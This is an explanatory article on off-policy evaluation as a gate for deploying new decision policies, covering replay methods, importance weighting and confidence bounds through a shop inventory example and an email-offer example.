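# Off-policy confidence bounds as a deployment gate: screening and ranking candidate policies from logged data

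## Policies, logged data and the decision to deploy

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would have performed, using data collected while a different rule was running. It belongs to statistics and to reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from rewards. Organisations use it in online advertising, product recommendation, customer support and stock control, mostly as a filter before deployment. They have a rule in service and several proposed replacements, and they want to know which replacement they can adopt without ending up worse off.

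A shop sells a single product. Every evening the manager counts the stock and places an order, which arrives five days later. The current rule is to order enough to bring the units on the shelf, plus those already on their way, up to a target of 60. Each unit left over at night costs €1, and each customer who finds the shelf empty costs €10. The shop has a year of daily records and must decide which of four proposals, if any, may go live next month. The first keeps the current rule but caps any single order at 15 units. The second raises the target before holidays and promotions, the third orders only 70% of the shortfall, and the fourth orders the same quantity every day.

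*InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies nearly this problem on real retail data, with the same five-day delay and ten-to-one cost ratio. It uses 365 days of records to choose the ordering rule for the next 30 days. A language model writes the proposed rules as short programs, but the decision would be the same if the manager had written them by hand.

### Terms

A policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In the shop, the situation covers the stock, the orders in transit, the day of the week and any promotion, and the action is the quantity ordered. The baseline, written π₀, is the policy that a replacement must perform at least as well as. Here it is the current rule. A candidate is a proposed policy that nobody has yet run live. The logging policy is whichever policy was running when the shop made its records. This is often the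 baseline, but if the manager changed the rule last month, most of the year's log comes from the old one.

The propensity of a record is the probability with which the logging policy chose the action in it. A strict rule gives its own choice a propensity of 1 and every other quantity a probability of 0. If the manager had instead deliberately varied the orders on low-stock evenings, ordering 40 units with probability 0.8 and 60 units with probability 0.2, a record of a 60-unit order on such an evening would have a propensity of 0.2. Randomised experiments fix propensities by design. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (Alves, Laurentino and colleagues, 2026) reuses a marketing trial with 64,000 records and three equally likely versions of an email campaign, so every propensity in it is one third.

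The value of a policy is its expected reward:

The value of a policy π is its expected reward, V(π) = E[r], where the situation x is drawn from those the shop faces, the action a is drawn from π(x), and the reward r is drawn given x and a.

Where the records hold costs, the reward is the cost with a minus sign. The gain of a candidate is its value minus the baseline's, or equally the cost it saves:

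G(π) = V(π) − V(π₀) = C(π₀) − C(π).

If the current rule costs €1,000 in an average month and the capped rule costs €940, the capped rule has a gain of €60. Regret is the value lost by choosing one policy when a better one was available, V(π\*) − V(π), where π\* is the best policy on offer. If the best rule would cost €900, choosing the capped rule has a regret of €40 and keeping the current rule has a regret of €100. Keeping the current rule always has a gain of zero, so it can never fall below the baseline, but its regret can still be large.

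### Why past averages mislead

If the manager sorted the year's days by order size and compared average costs, large orders would look costly because of the shortages that prompted them. The current rule orders a lot when stock is low, which is also when customers find the shelf empty.

In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) show how overall success rates can mislead, using a comparison of two kidney-stone treatments, each given to 350 patients. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure had the higher overall rate because doctors used it mostly for small stones, which are easier to treat.

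The value of a policy such as "surgery for everyone" is the expected success rate if every patient had surgery, which can differ from the average among the patients who got it. About 51% of the 700 patients had small stones. Weighting each treatment's success rates for small and large stones by that mix gives roughly 83% for surgery and 78% for the alternative. The raw rates are the reverse, roughly 78% for surgery and 83% for the alternative.

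That repair works only if stone size was the only thing that influenced doctors' choices. Bottou and colleagues found a similar reversal in three hours of data from the Bing search engine. The second advertisement on a page drew more clicks overall when the first had a high predicted click rate, but fewer once they split the pages by the second advertisement's own predicted click rate. They warn that another unknown factor could reverse the conclusion again. Randomisation removes this worry because a coin toss is independent of every such factor, known or not, which is the reason to record propensities.

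Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, treat evaluation as a counterfactual question about what would have happened if the candidate policy had been in charge when the data were collected. We can estimate the answer by reweighting the records with the propensities or by rerunning the candidate against recorded events. Reweighting fails if the logging policy never took the actions that the candidate would take, because there are then no records of those actions to reweight. Rerunning does not need such records when the log contains events that would have happened under any policy, such as each day's demand. Huang and colleagues use rerunning to test ordering rules that nobody had deployed.

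### Why not simply try it?

A live experiment, or A/B test, estimates a candidate policy's value directly by splitting users at random between the old policy and the new one. Bottou and colleagues object that such tests require fully implementing every idea, typically take a couple of months in their setting, and compete for limited traffic. *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (2023) adds that a poor policy may harm users while it runs.

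How much these drawbacks matter depends on who is running the test. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports from a workshop with 26 experts that platforms with over ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, typically lasting between three days and three months. For them, one more test is routine. The shop, by contrast, has one shelf and cannot follow two ordering rules on it at once. Trying four candidates for a month each would take four months, and the manager would then be comparing a rule that ran in March with one that ran in June. The objection is even stronger in medicine because, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) points out, a clinical trial cannot keep assigning patients to a harmful treatment while an algorithm learns.

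### What a confidence interval guarantees

An estimate from one year of records would have been different in another year, even with the same underlying demand. A confidence interval, with lower end L and upper end U, allows for this variation. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) formally defines the interval for a policy's value as one that misses the true value with probability at most α, whatever the distribution of situations and rewards. Setting α to 0.05 gives a 95% interval. The same definition applies to a gain.

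The 95% probability refers to the random draw of the data. Suppose a thousand shops have the same true gain, and each applies the same valid procedure to its own year of records. On average, at least 950 of them would obtain an interval that contains the gain. A manager who holds one such interval, say €20 to €80, cannot tell whether it contains the true gain. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, stresses that the 95% also depends on every assumption behind the calculation being correct. To say that this particular rule has a 95% chance of being good, the manager would also need a prior distribution over how large gains tend to be.

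Trained people routinely misread confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 surveys of how people read statistical results. In one survey, only about 2% of 562 Dutch students and researchers recognised that all six statements they were given about a 95% interval were false. Experience made almost no difference. Other researchers have criticised that questionnaire's design, but the same difficulty appears in surveys that used different questions.

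The misreading affects deployment decisions. Suppose a chain of shops screens 1,000 candidates, of which 950 change nothing and 50 are real improvements. It adopts any candidate whose 95% interval lies wholly above zero. If the error is split evenly between the two ends of the interval, about 2.5% of the candidates that change nothing will pass, or 24 of them. If the logs are large enough to detect 80% of the real improvements, 40 of those will pass too. About 37% of the adopted rules then change nothing, even though the intervals have their stated 95% coverage.

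Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, apply the same arithmetic to a published web test that reported a 337% rise in conversion rate, from 3 of 82 visitors to 12 of 75. They estimate that the test had about a 3% chance of detecting a realistic effect. Even if a third of tested ideas were improvements, 63% of the positive results from tests that weak would be false.

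A long-run error rate is still a sensible basis for a rule of action. Jerzy Neyman introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s. According to Lytsy and colleagues, he saw them as a way to adjust behaviour and did not claim that they support reasoning about the truth of a particular case. A deployment gate is such a rule, since the shop applies it month after month.

Most decisions involve several intervals at once, so the guarantee has to cover all of them. The coverage event is the event that every interval used in the decision contains its true value:

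L(π) ≤ G(π) ≤ U(π) for every candidate π under comparison.

Huang and colleagues require the bounds for all candidates to hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, for a chosen δ. This is stricter than giving each candidate its own 95% interval. If twenty such intervals erred independently, all twenty would hold only about 36% of the time.

### The two-step rule

With an interval for each candidate's gain, the decision takes two steps. The first is the gate, which keeps the candidates whose lower bound reaches a threshold τ:

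S = {π : L(π) ≥ τ}.

The second chooses among the survivors by upper bound, and falls back on the baseline if there are none:

deploy the π in S with the largest U(π); if S is empty, deploy π₀.

Huang and colleagues use this rule and set τ to allow for how much gains in live use may differ from gains on the log. Invented figures for the shop, in euros a month, illustrate the rule.

| Candidate | Estimated gain | L | U |
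|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each order | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Higher target before holidays and promotions | 90 | −20 | 200 |
| 70% of the shortfall | 45 | 5 | 85 |
| Same quantity every day | −10 | −35 | 15 |

With τ = 0, the capped rule and the 70% rule pass. The holiday rule has the best estimate and by far the highest upper bound, but it fails because its interval includes a loss of €20 a month. The shop deploys the 70% rule because its upper bound is €85, against €80 for the capped rule. At τ = 10 only the capped rule passes, and at τ = 25 no rule passes, so the shop keeps the current one. If the coverage event holds, no policy that passes at τ = 0 can have a negative gain, since its gain is at least L and L is at least 0.

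The second step chooses the 70% rule, even though the capped rule has both the better estimate and the better lower bound, because it is deliberately optimistic. Once the gate has dealt with the risk of loss, this step selects the candidate whose gain could still turn out largest. Other methods are cautious in both steps. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) considers how many answers a language model should draw before keeping the best one. It picks the number with the highest lower bound on improvement over a single answer, and reverts to a single answer if no lower bound is positive. On the shop's figures, such a method would deploy the capped rule. Both approaches use a gate, as does *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), which adopts a new policy only with a high-probability certificate that it beats the baseline.

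### Estimating, testing and launching

People use the same log to estimate a policy's value, choose which policies to test live, and choose which policy to launch. They often conflate these decisions, but each requires something different from the log.

*Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) argues that many practitioners care less about the exact value of one policy than about selecting or ranking a set of them. An estimator that overstated every candidate's value by €100 a month would be useless for the shop's budget but would still rank the candidates correctly. However, it would make the deployment gate unreliable, because the shop knows the baseline's costs from its own books, and every candidate would seem €100 a month better relative to that baseline than it is.

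A shortlist for live testing can tolerate more error than a direct decision to deploy. *SCOPE-RL* (2023), which presents a software library for this work, describes a workflow in which off-policy estimates pick the top k candidates, where k is the number of tests the organisation can run, and live experiments then pick the winner. A mediocre candidate on the list wastes a test slot, whereas a harmful one hurts the users in its test group. To guard against the second risk, *Contextual Bandit Applications in Customer Support Bot* (2021) let a new policy into a live experiment only if its estimated reward was higher than the logging policy's and the estimate had low variance. Alves and colleagues also use their estimates as a screen. Their candidates keep learning once they are live, but the log can only be used to score a fixed rule, so the live ranking may differ from the estimated one.

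The decision to launch also depends on considerations that no log contains. The participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop agreed that estimated effects are one of several inputs, which also include judgements about costs and benefits that the metrics don't capture. For the shop, these costs might include a supplier's minimum order or the time staff need to learn a new routine.

The two-step rule can be used to choose policies for a live test or for launch. Huang and colleagues deploy straight from the log, without a live test. Karampatziakis and colleagues propose "gated deployment", in which a candidate waits in a staging area while the current policy continues to collect data. The candidate takes over once those data reject the hypothesis that the current policy is better. If the rule wrongly passes a candidate, a live test exposes part of the traffic to it for a few weeks, whereas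 direct deployment exposes every customer until someone notices. A manager could therefore reasonably set τ at zero for a live test and well above zero for direct deployment.

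## What a replay of the log estimates

The gate uses estimated gains from a replay, in which an analyst estimates from the log how a candidate policy would have performed. "Replay" can refer to at least three procedures, and a log that suits one may be useless for another. Which procedures a log suits depends largely on whether it records what each possible action would have earned or only what the chosen action earned.

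| Procedure | What the log must hold | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full recomputation | Every outside event that affects the result, such as demand or bids, plus known rules for turning actions into results | What would this policy have earned if the same events had occurred? |
| Match-and-keep | Situation, action and reward, with each action chosen uniformly at random | What would this policy earn on average in situations like the logged ones? |
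| Importance weighting | Situation, action, reward and propensity, with some chance of every action the candidate would take | The same question as for match-and-keep |

"Experience replay" is a training technique in which a learning program stores its past actions and rewards and repeatedly reuses them to update its policy. The procedures in the table instead estimate how good a policy is.

### Recomputing from recorded events

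Full recomputation suits the shop's stock control because customers come in wanting the product whatever the manager ordered. The analyst starts with the stock on the first day of the log. For each day, she adds the order that arrives, subtracts the demand, charges the costs, and lets the candidate place its next order from the stock it would then have had. With D for the day's demand, J for the units arriving and I for the stock left at night:

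Iₜ = max(Iₜ₋₁ + Jₜ − Dₜ, 0)

costₜ = 1 × Iₜ + 10 × max(Dₜ − Iₜ₋₁ − Jₜ, 0).

Suppose customers wanted 42 units on a day when the current rule had 30 available. Twelve customers left without one, at a cost of €120. If the holiday rule had 50 units available that day, eight would have been left over, at a cost of €8, so it would have saved €112. The estimated monthly gain is the sum of these daily differences over the year, divided by twelve.

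Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, set out the conditions for this to work. Outside inputs, written ξ, must evolve independently of the policy's actions, and the analyst must know how inputs and actions together determine the next state and the reward. The only unknown is then the distribution of the inputs, and the log supplies samples from it. A policy's value is the average, over input sequences, of what it would earn on each one:

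V(π) = E_ξ[V(π, ξ)].

This formula does not use the old policy's actions, so the shop can evaluate a policy of ordering the same quantity every day even though it has never ordered that way.

Recomputation also evaluates every policy on the same days, which makes comparisons more precise. A month of heavy demand raises the costs of both the current rule and the candidate, and most of the rise cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other. If each rule's monthly cost has a standard deviation of €200 and the two costs have a correlation of 0.95, their difference has a standard deviation of about €63. If the analyst compared the rules over different months with uncorrelated costs, it would be about €283.

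The log has to record demand, however, and most shops record sales, which are the smaller of demand and stock. On the day described above, the till would record 30 sales, although demand was 42. If the analyst replayed 30 as the demand, the current rule would appear to cost nothing and the holiday rule would appear to waste €20 on leftover stock, when switching to it would actually save €112. In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) built a simulator for ordering policies from Amazon's history. They corrected for missing demand by counting visits to a product's web page while it was out of stock and estimating how many would have led to a purchase. A shop without such data has to estimate the missing demand in some other way. They also point out that a supplier's delivery time may be missing for weeks when the retailer placed no orders.

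Some events look external but depend on the policy. In an example from *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025), a retailer has ten units in New York and none in Los Angeles, so it ships four units from New York to meet demand in Los Angeles. A policy that kept stock in both cities would produce different shipments. A replay can therefore reuse the recorded customer demand but not the recorded shipments, so the researchers train a model to predict shipments.

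Auctions raise the same issue. Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Support-aware offline policy selection for advertising marketplaces*, evaluate rules for setting the reserve price, the lowest price a platform will accept for an advertising slot. If f is the candidate's reserve price, b the highest recorded bid and p the recorded payment, a slot that sold in the log earns

max(p, f) if b ≥ f, and 0 otherwise.

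If the top bid was €3 and the winner paid €2, a reserve of €2.50 would have raised the payment to €2.50, and a reserve of €3.50 would have left the slot unsold. Shekhar and Howard consider only reserves at least as high as the logged one. Their formula counts only slots that sold, so it would leave out any extra sales from a lower reserve.

Shekhar and Howard's best rule raised replayed revenue by 47.66% in one season of public bidding logs and by 43.87% in the next, with the rule unchanged. Both figures assume that advertisers would have made the same bids under the new reserve prices. The second season therefore shows that the rule works on new auctions, but not how bidders would react to it. Shekhar and Howard describe their result as a screen, not as a live effect.

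Many systems can recompute only part of the outcome. *Practical Constrained Optimization of Auction Mechanisms in E-Commerce Sponsored Search Advertising* (2018) describes a replay at Alibaba. The logs hold the bids and predicted click rates of every ad in an auction, including those that lost, so the researchers can work out which ads would have won under a new rule. They cannot know whether users would have clicked on those ads, so they use the predicted click rates, adjusted to make their average match the actual rate.

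*Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) tests how closely a recomputation matches reality by comparing Amazon's simulator with two real deployments of new ordering policies. The first deployment covered about 20,000 products for a year, and the second covered about 100,000 products for three months. The simulator used the demand that actually occurred and simulated one week at a time from the real stock levels. Its total for goods arriving at warehouses differed from the real total by 13.2% on average in the first deployment and 11.8% in the second.

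The simulator was much more accurate for sales than for order quantities. In the first deployment, a regression of real on simulated values for individual products gave a slope of almost exactly 1 for sales but only about 0.7 for order quantities. These errors arose even though the simulator restarted from the true stock every week. A year-long replay has no restarts, so its errors could build up. But an error that affects the baseline and the candidate equally cancels out when the gain is calculated.

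### Keeping the records that match

A news site that shows a visitor one article learns whether the visitor clicked on it and nothing about the other articles. The log has no demand figure or bid from which to compute the missing clicks. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) proposed a simple procedure for such logs. The analyst goes through the records one at a time and keeps a record only if the candidate policy would have shown the same article. The estimate is the average reward over the records she kept.

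This gives the right answer on average if the site chose among K articles uniformly at random. Write v(x, a) for the expected reward of action a in situation x. Whatever the situation, the logged article matches the candidate's choice with probability 1/K, so the kept records contain the same mix of situations as the whole log:

E[r | kept] = E[(1/K) × v(x, π(x))] / (1/K) = E[v(x, π(x))] = V(π).

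The analyst keeps only one record in K, so with 20 articles she needs about 200,000 records to keep 10,000.

Li and colleagues tested the replay procedure on the Yahoo front page. Over ten days in November 2009, they collected about 40 million records from visitors who saw articles chosen at random from the roughly 20 available at any moment. On the same days, a real serving policy picked the articles for another group of visitors. The policy's replayed click rate was very close to its live click rate each day. To get this agreement, the researchers had to count repeated views of an article by the same visitor as one view, because visitors in the live group kept seeing the same article and may have tired of it. Since both groups visited on the same days, the test provides little evidence about whether a replay of last month's log predicts next month's click rate.

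The procedure also works for candidates that keep learning while they run. Each kept record is added to the candidate's history, and under uniform logging that history has the same distribution as it would in live use. A single replay can still give a misleading estimate. Li and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that picks either a perfect action or a worthless one based on the first visitor, then repeats that action for every later visitor. Its expected reward is 0.5, but every replay gives either 0 or 1, however long the log is.

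Most companies do not choose actions uniformly at random. Suppose the shop emails each customer either a discount voucher or an offer of free delivery. It sends the discount to 80% of new customers and 20% of regular customers, choosing at random within each group, and the two groups are equally large. The candidate sends everyone the discount. If new customers with a discount spend €10 on average and regular customers spend €30, the candidate's true value is €20 per customer. But four out of five matching records come from new customers, so match-and-keep approaches 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = €14 as the log grows. In general, writing μ for the logging policy, it converges to

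E[μ(π(x) | x) × v(x, π(x))] / E[μ(π(x) | x)],

which gives too much weight to situations where the old policy tended to agree with the candidate. This error can change the decision. If free delivery brings in €7 from a new customer and €26 from a regular one, the current policy is worth €18.10. The candidate would really gain €1.90 per customer, but match-and-keep would eventually show it losing €4.10.

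One repair, called rejection sampling, is to skip some matching records at random. In the email example, the analyst would keep every match from regular customers but only a quarter from new customers, which restores the equal mix and leaves her 20% of the log. In *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues study what happens if she keeps more. They accept a match with probability c × π(a | x)/p, where p is the propensity. If c is small enough that this probability never exceeds 1, the estimate stays unbiased. A larger c keeps more records but adds some bias, which can accumulate over the history of a candidate that learns.

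### Weighting the records

Importance weighting uses all the matching records and corrects for how likely each one was. The weight of record i is the candidate's probability of the logged action divided by the propensity:

wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ, and V̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ.

An action that the logging policy took only one time in five counts five times, standing in for the four occasions when a similar customer got something else. Agarwal and Kakade trace the estimator back to work by Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. It takes two lines to show that it is unbiased. For a given situation x:

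E[w × r | x] = Σₐ μ(a | x) × [π(a | x)/μ(a | x)] × v(x, a)

= Σₐ π(a | x) × v(x, a), and averaging this over situations gives V(π).

The cancellation in the second line requires that the logging policy have some chance of taking every action the candidate might take, and that the propensities be correct. If the logging policy was also the baseline, the plain average of the logged rewards estimates the baseline's value. Subtracting that average from the candidate's estimated value gives the estimated gain.

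Here are eight records from the shop's emails. The candidate policy always sends the discount, so a record of a free-delivery email gets a weight of zero.

| Record | Customer | Offer sent | Propensity | Spent (€) | Weight | Weight × spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New | Discount | 0.8 | 8 | 1.25 | 10 |
| 2 | New | Discount | 0.8 | 12 | 1.25 | 15 |
| 3 | Regular | Delivery | 0.8 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
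| 4 | New | Delivery | 0.2 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Regular | Discount | 0.2 | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| 6 | New | Discount | 0.8 | 10 | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| 7 | Regular | Delivery | 0.8 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Regular | Delivery | 0.8 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 146 | 8.75 | 187.5 |

Match-and-keep averages records 1, 2, 5 and 6: (8 + 12 + 30 + 10)/4 = €15. Plain weighting divides the last column's total by the number of records: 187.5/8 = €23.44. Self-normalised weighting divides the same total by the sum of the weights: 187.5/8.75 = €21.43. The average customer in the log spent 146/8 = €18.25, so the match-and-keep estimate is €3.25 per customer lower than the log average, while the weighted estimates are €5.19 and €3.18 higher.

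Plain weighting is right on average, but a single record supplies 150 of the 187.5. Had that regular customer received free delivery, the estimate would have fallen from €23.44 to €4.69. Agarwal and Kakade give the variance as

Var(V̂) = (1/n) × {E[w²σ²] + Var(w × v)},

where σ² is the variance of the reward for a given situation and action. The weights enter squared, so a few large ones can dominate. The second term can be large even when rewards involve no chance at all, because the logging policy's random choices still decide which records match.

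### Trading bias for variance

Clipping replaces every weight above a limit c with c. With a limit of 4, record 5 contributes 120 instead of 150, and the estimate falls to €19.69. Over many logs the clipped estimate would average €17, a bias of €3 below the true €20, though it happens to be close for this log. If everyone in a group spends the same amount, this clipped estimate has a smaller mean squared error (its variance plus its squared bias) than plain weighting for logs of up to 77 records. From 78 records on, plain weighting does better, because its variance keeps shrinking while the clipped estimate's bias stays the same. Another version, which Agarwal and Kakade attribute to Bottou and colleagues, drops the records with large weights.

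Clipping can only make a candidate look worse when rewards are positive, which is a safe error for a gate. But if the rewards are costs recorded as negative numbers, as in the shop's stock control, clipping shrinks the costs and makes the candidate look better than it is.

Self-normalised weighting has the formula

V̂ = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The weights average 1 in expectation, but they average 1.09 in the eight records. If every customer had spent €100 more, the plain estimate would therefore have risen by €109, and the self-normalised estimate by exactly €100. The self-normalised estimate also never falls outside the range of observed rewards. When logging is uniform and the candidate always makes a definite choice, all matching records have the same weight, so the self-normalised estimate equals match-and-keep.

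In return, the analyst accepts a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the email example, the self-normalised estimate is on average about €2.60 too low with eight records and about 2 cents too low with 800. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that another correction does at least as well in large samples. It subtracts a constant β from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

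V̂ = β + (1/n) Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − β).

This estimate is unbiased for any β fixed in advance. Jeunen and Gupta show that self-normalising is equivalent, in large samples, to setting β to the candidate's true value. The choice with the lowest variance, β\* = Cov(w, wr)/Var(w), is usually different. It is €28.82 in the email example. Estimating β\* from the same log reintroduces a bias of order 1/n, which the analyst can avoid by estimating β\* on a separate part of the data. Jeunen and Gupta still regard self-normalising as a convenient default for very small samples.

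Doubly robust estimation adds a model, r̂(x, a), that predicts the reward of any action in any situation. Using the predictions alone is called the direct method. The doubly robust estimate starts from those predictions and uses the weighted records to correct their errors:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ {r̂(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ[rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)]},

where r̂(x, π) is the predicted reward of the candidate's choice. Suppose the model predicts that with a discount new customers will spend €12 and regular customers €24. The direct method gives €18 for the eight records. The correction is [1.25 × (−4 + 0 − 2) + 5 × 6]/8 = €2.81, so the doubly robust estimate is €20.81. The big weight of 5 now multiplies a prediction error of €6 and not the full €30.

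*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) derives the bias of each method when both the model and the propensities may be wrong. If the predictions are all €6 too low, the direct method is off by €6. If the assumed propensities are all wrong by 10% and the true value is €20, plain weighting is off by about €2. The bias of the doubly robust estimate is the product of the two errors, here 10% of €6, or 60 cents, so the estimate is unbiased if either the model or the propensities are correct. The paper also compares the methods on nine public classification datasets with known true values. The direct method had a large bias, and doubly robust estimation had lower total error than plain weighting. But the propensities in those tests were exact, which favours any method that relies on them.

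The analyst should not fit the model on the same records used to evaluate the candidate policy. Agarwal and Kakade describe the usual remedy: split the log in half, fit a model on each half, use each model to evaluate the candidate on the other half, and average the two results.

The next table compares the methods on the email example. Its last two columns are calculated on the assumption that spending is constant within each group. The standard deviation measures how much an estimate would vary from one log of 800 records to another.

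| Method | Estimate from the eight records (€) | Average with unlimited records (€) | Standard deviation with 800 records (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match-and-keep | 15.00 | 14 | 0.40 |
| Plain weighting | 23.44 | 20 | 1.55 |
| Weights clipped at 4 | 19.69 | 17 | 1.23 |
| Self-normalised | 21.43 | 20 | 0.63 |
| Best constant β | 20.74 | 20 | 0.43 |
| Direct method | 18.00 | 18 | 0.21 |
| Doubly robust | 20.81 | 20 | 0.46 |

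The direct method's estimates vary least, followed by match-and-keep's, but both methods converge to the wrong value. An analyst who judged the methods only by the stability of their estimates would pick the direct method, whose estimate here stays €2 too low no matter how many records she has.

Doubly robust estimation does well here because the model is fairly good. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, show that no method can improve on plain weighting by more than a constant factor in the worst case when there is no reliable model and situations rarely repeat. In their experiments, the doubly robust estimate usually beat plain weighting, but the direct method sometimes beat both by a wide margin. They therefore propose a method that switches to the model's predictions where the weights are large.

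### Why long sequences are harder

An email to one customer barely affects the next customer. A stock order, by contrast, changes how much the shop will have on the shelf next week, and so changes the later decisions too. To apply importance weighting to such a sequence, the analyst has to multiply the ratios for all its steps:

w₁:ₜ = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρₜ, where ρₜ = π(aₜ | xₜ)/μ(aₜ | xₜ).

If the logging policy chose between two order sizes by coin toss every evening and the candidate always picked the larger one, each matching step would have a ratio of 2. A sequence that matched on all 20 evenings would then have a weight of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. On average, only one sequence in 1,048,576 would match on all 20, and the rest would have a weight of zero. The estimate is still unbiased, but in almost any log of realistic size it would be exactly zero.

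The same problem develops more slowly when the policies differ only slightly. Suppose the squared ratio averages 1.1 at each step, regardless of what happened in earlier steps. The squared weight of the whole sequence then averages about 17 after 30 steps and more than 10¹⁵ after 365. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem the "curse of horizon", where the horizon is the number of steps.

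A common improvement is to weight each reward only by the ratios up to its own step, since later actions cannot affect earlier rewards. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, set out the two versions:

whole sequence: V̂ = (1/n) Σ w₁:H × (r₁ + … + r_H)

step by step: V̂ = (1/n) Σ (w₁:₁r₁ + w₁:₂r₂ + … + w₁:H r_H),

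where H is the horizon and the sum runs over the n recorded sequences. The variance of both can still grow exponentially with H. Nor is the step-by-step version always the better one, as Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found. For example, if every sequence pays €1 at the first step and takes it back at the second, the whole-sequence estimate is always exactly zero, which is correct. The step-by-step estimate varies, because it gives the two payments different weights.

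*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* avoids the product by comparing how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. Yin and colleagues show that, with a limited number of states and actions, the best methods of this kind have a mean squared error that grows with H² rather than exponentially. These methods need a log that covers every state the candidate would reach, and the analyst has to estimate the visiting rates from the data. If she groups states too coarsely, for instance by recording stock only as "high" or "low", the estimate can have a bias that more records will not remove.

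If the shop has recorded demand, it can evaluate its ordering rules without these weights. Its current rule is strict, so the logged orders contain no random variation for importance weighting to use. With full recomputation, the shop can simulate a candidate rule for all 365 days, and the long horizon adds only the errors in the recorded demand and the stock equations.

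## From replay estimates to confidence intervals

A replay produces one number per record, and the estimate is usually the average of those numbers. If the shop reruns two ordering rules on the same days, each number is the cost the new rule saves. If it reweights a log of emails, each number is a weighted reward, w × r. We write these numbers as X₁ to Xₙ and their average as X̄. The radius of a confidence interval allows for how far X̄ may be from the true value, and its size depends largely on what the analyst assumes about the X's.

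The formulas below assume that the records are independent. This is nearly true of separate visitors to a website. In the shop, Monday's leftover stock affects Tuesday's costs, so the shop should use longer blocks, such as months, as its records instead of days.

### Assuming only a range

If every X lies in a range of width R, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval with radius

R × √(ln(2/α) / 2n).

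Voráček and Orabona (2025), in *STaR-Bets*, set out the ingredients of a short proof. Rescale the X's to lie between 0 and 1, let V be their true mean, and pick any positive number ℓ. Hoeffding showed that

E[exp(ℓ(X − V) − ℓ²/8)] ≤ 1.

Because the records are independent, the product of these terms over all n records also has an expectation of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an expectation of at most 1 reaches 2/α with probability at most α/2. Unless that happens, taking logarithms gives

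X̄ − V < ln(2/α)/(nℓ) + ℓ/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when ℓ = √(8 ln(2/α)/n), where it equals √(ln(2/α)/(2n)). The same argument bounds errors in the other direction, using the other half of α. Multiplying by R undoes the rescaling.

For 10,000 independent paired gains that lie between −1 and 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.1, Hoeffding's 95% radius is 2 × √(3.69/20,000), or about 0.027. The calculation doesn't use the standard deviation, so gains that were always either −1 or 1 would get the same radius. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) describes Hoeffding's bounds as reasonably tight in the worst case but unable to adapt to data with lower variance.

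### Adding the observed variance

The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the sample standard deviation, s. Its radius is

s × √(2 ln(4/α)/n) + 7R ln(4/α) / (3(n − 1)).

*Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (2009) proves the empirical Bernstein bound by first bounding the unknown standard deviation from the sample and then bounding the mean. The two steps split the permitted error probability α, so the formula has 4/α where Hoeffding's has 2/α.

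For the 10,000 gains, the first term is 0.0030 and the second is 0.0020, so the radius is about 0.005. To get a radius that small from Hoeffding's inequality, the analyst would need about 295,000 records. The second term depends on the range, but it shrinks as 1/n, whereas Hoeffding's radius shrinks as 1/√n. In small samples the second term dominates, and with fewer than 74 of these gains the empirical Bernstein interval is wider than Hoeffding's.

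### Normal, Student-t and bootstrap intervals

The central limit theorem says that the average of many independent records has a nearly normal distribution. This gives the familiar 95% interval

X̄ ± 1.96 × s/√n,

with a radius of about 0.002 for the 10,000 gains. The next table compares the three radii for other sample sizes.

| Records | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
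| 100 | 0.272 | 0.236 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.086 | 0.030 | 0.0062 |
| 10,000 | 0.027 | 0.0050 | 0.0020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0027 | 0.00032 | 0.00020 |

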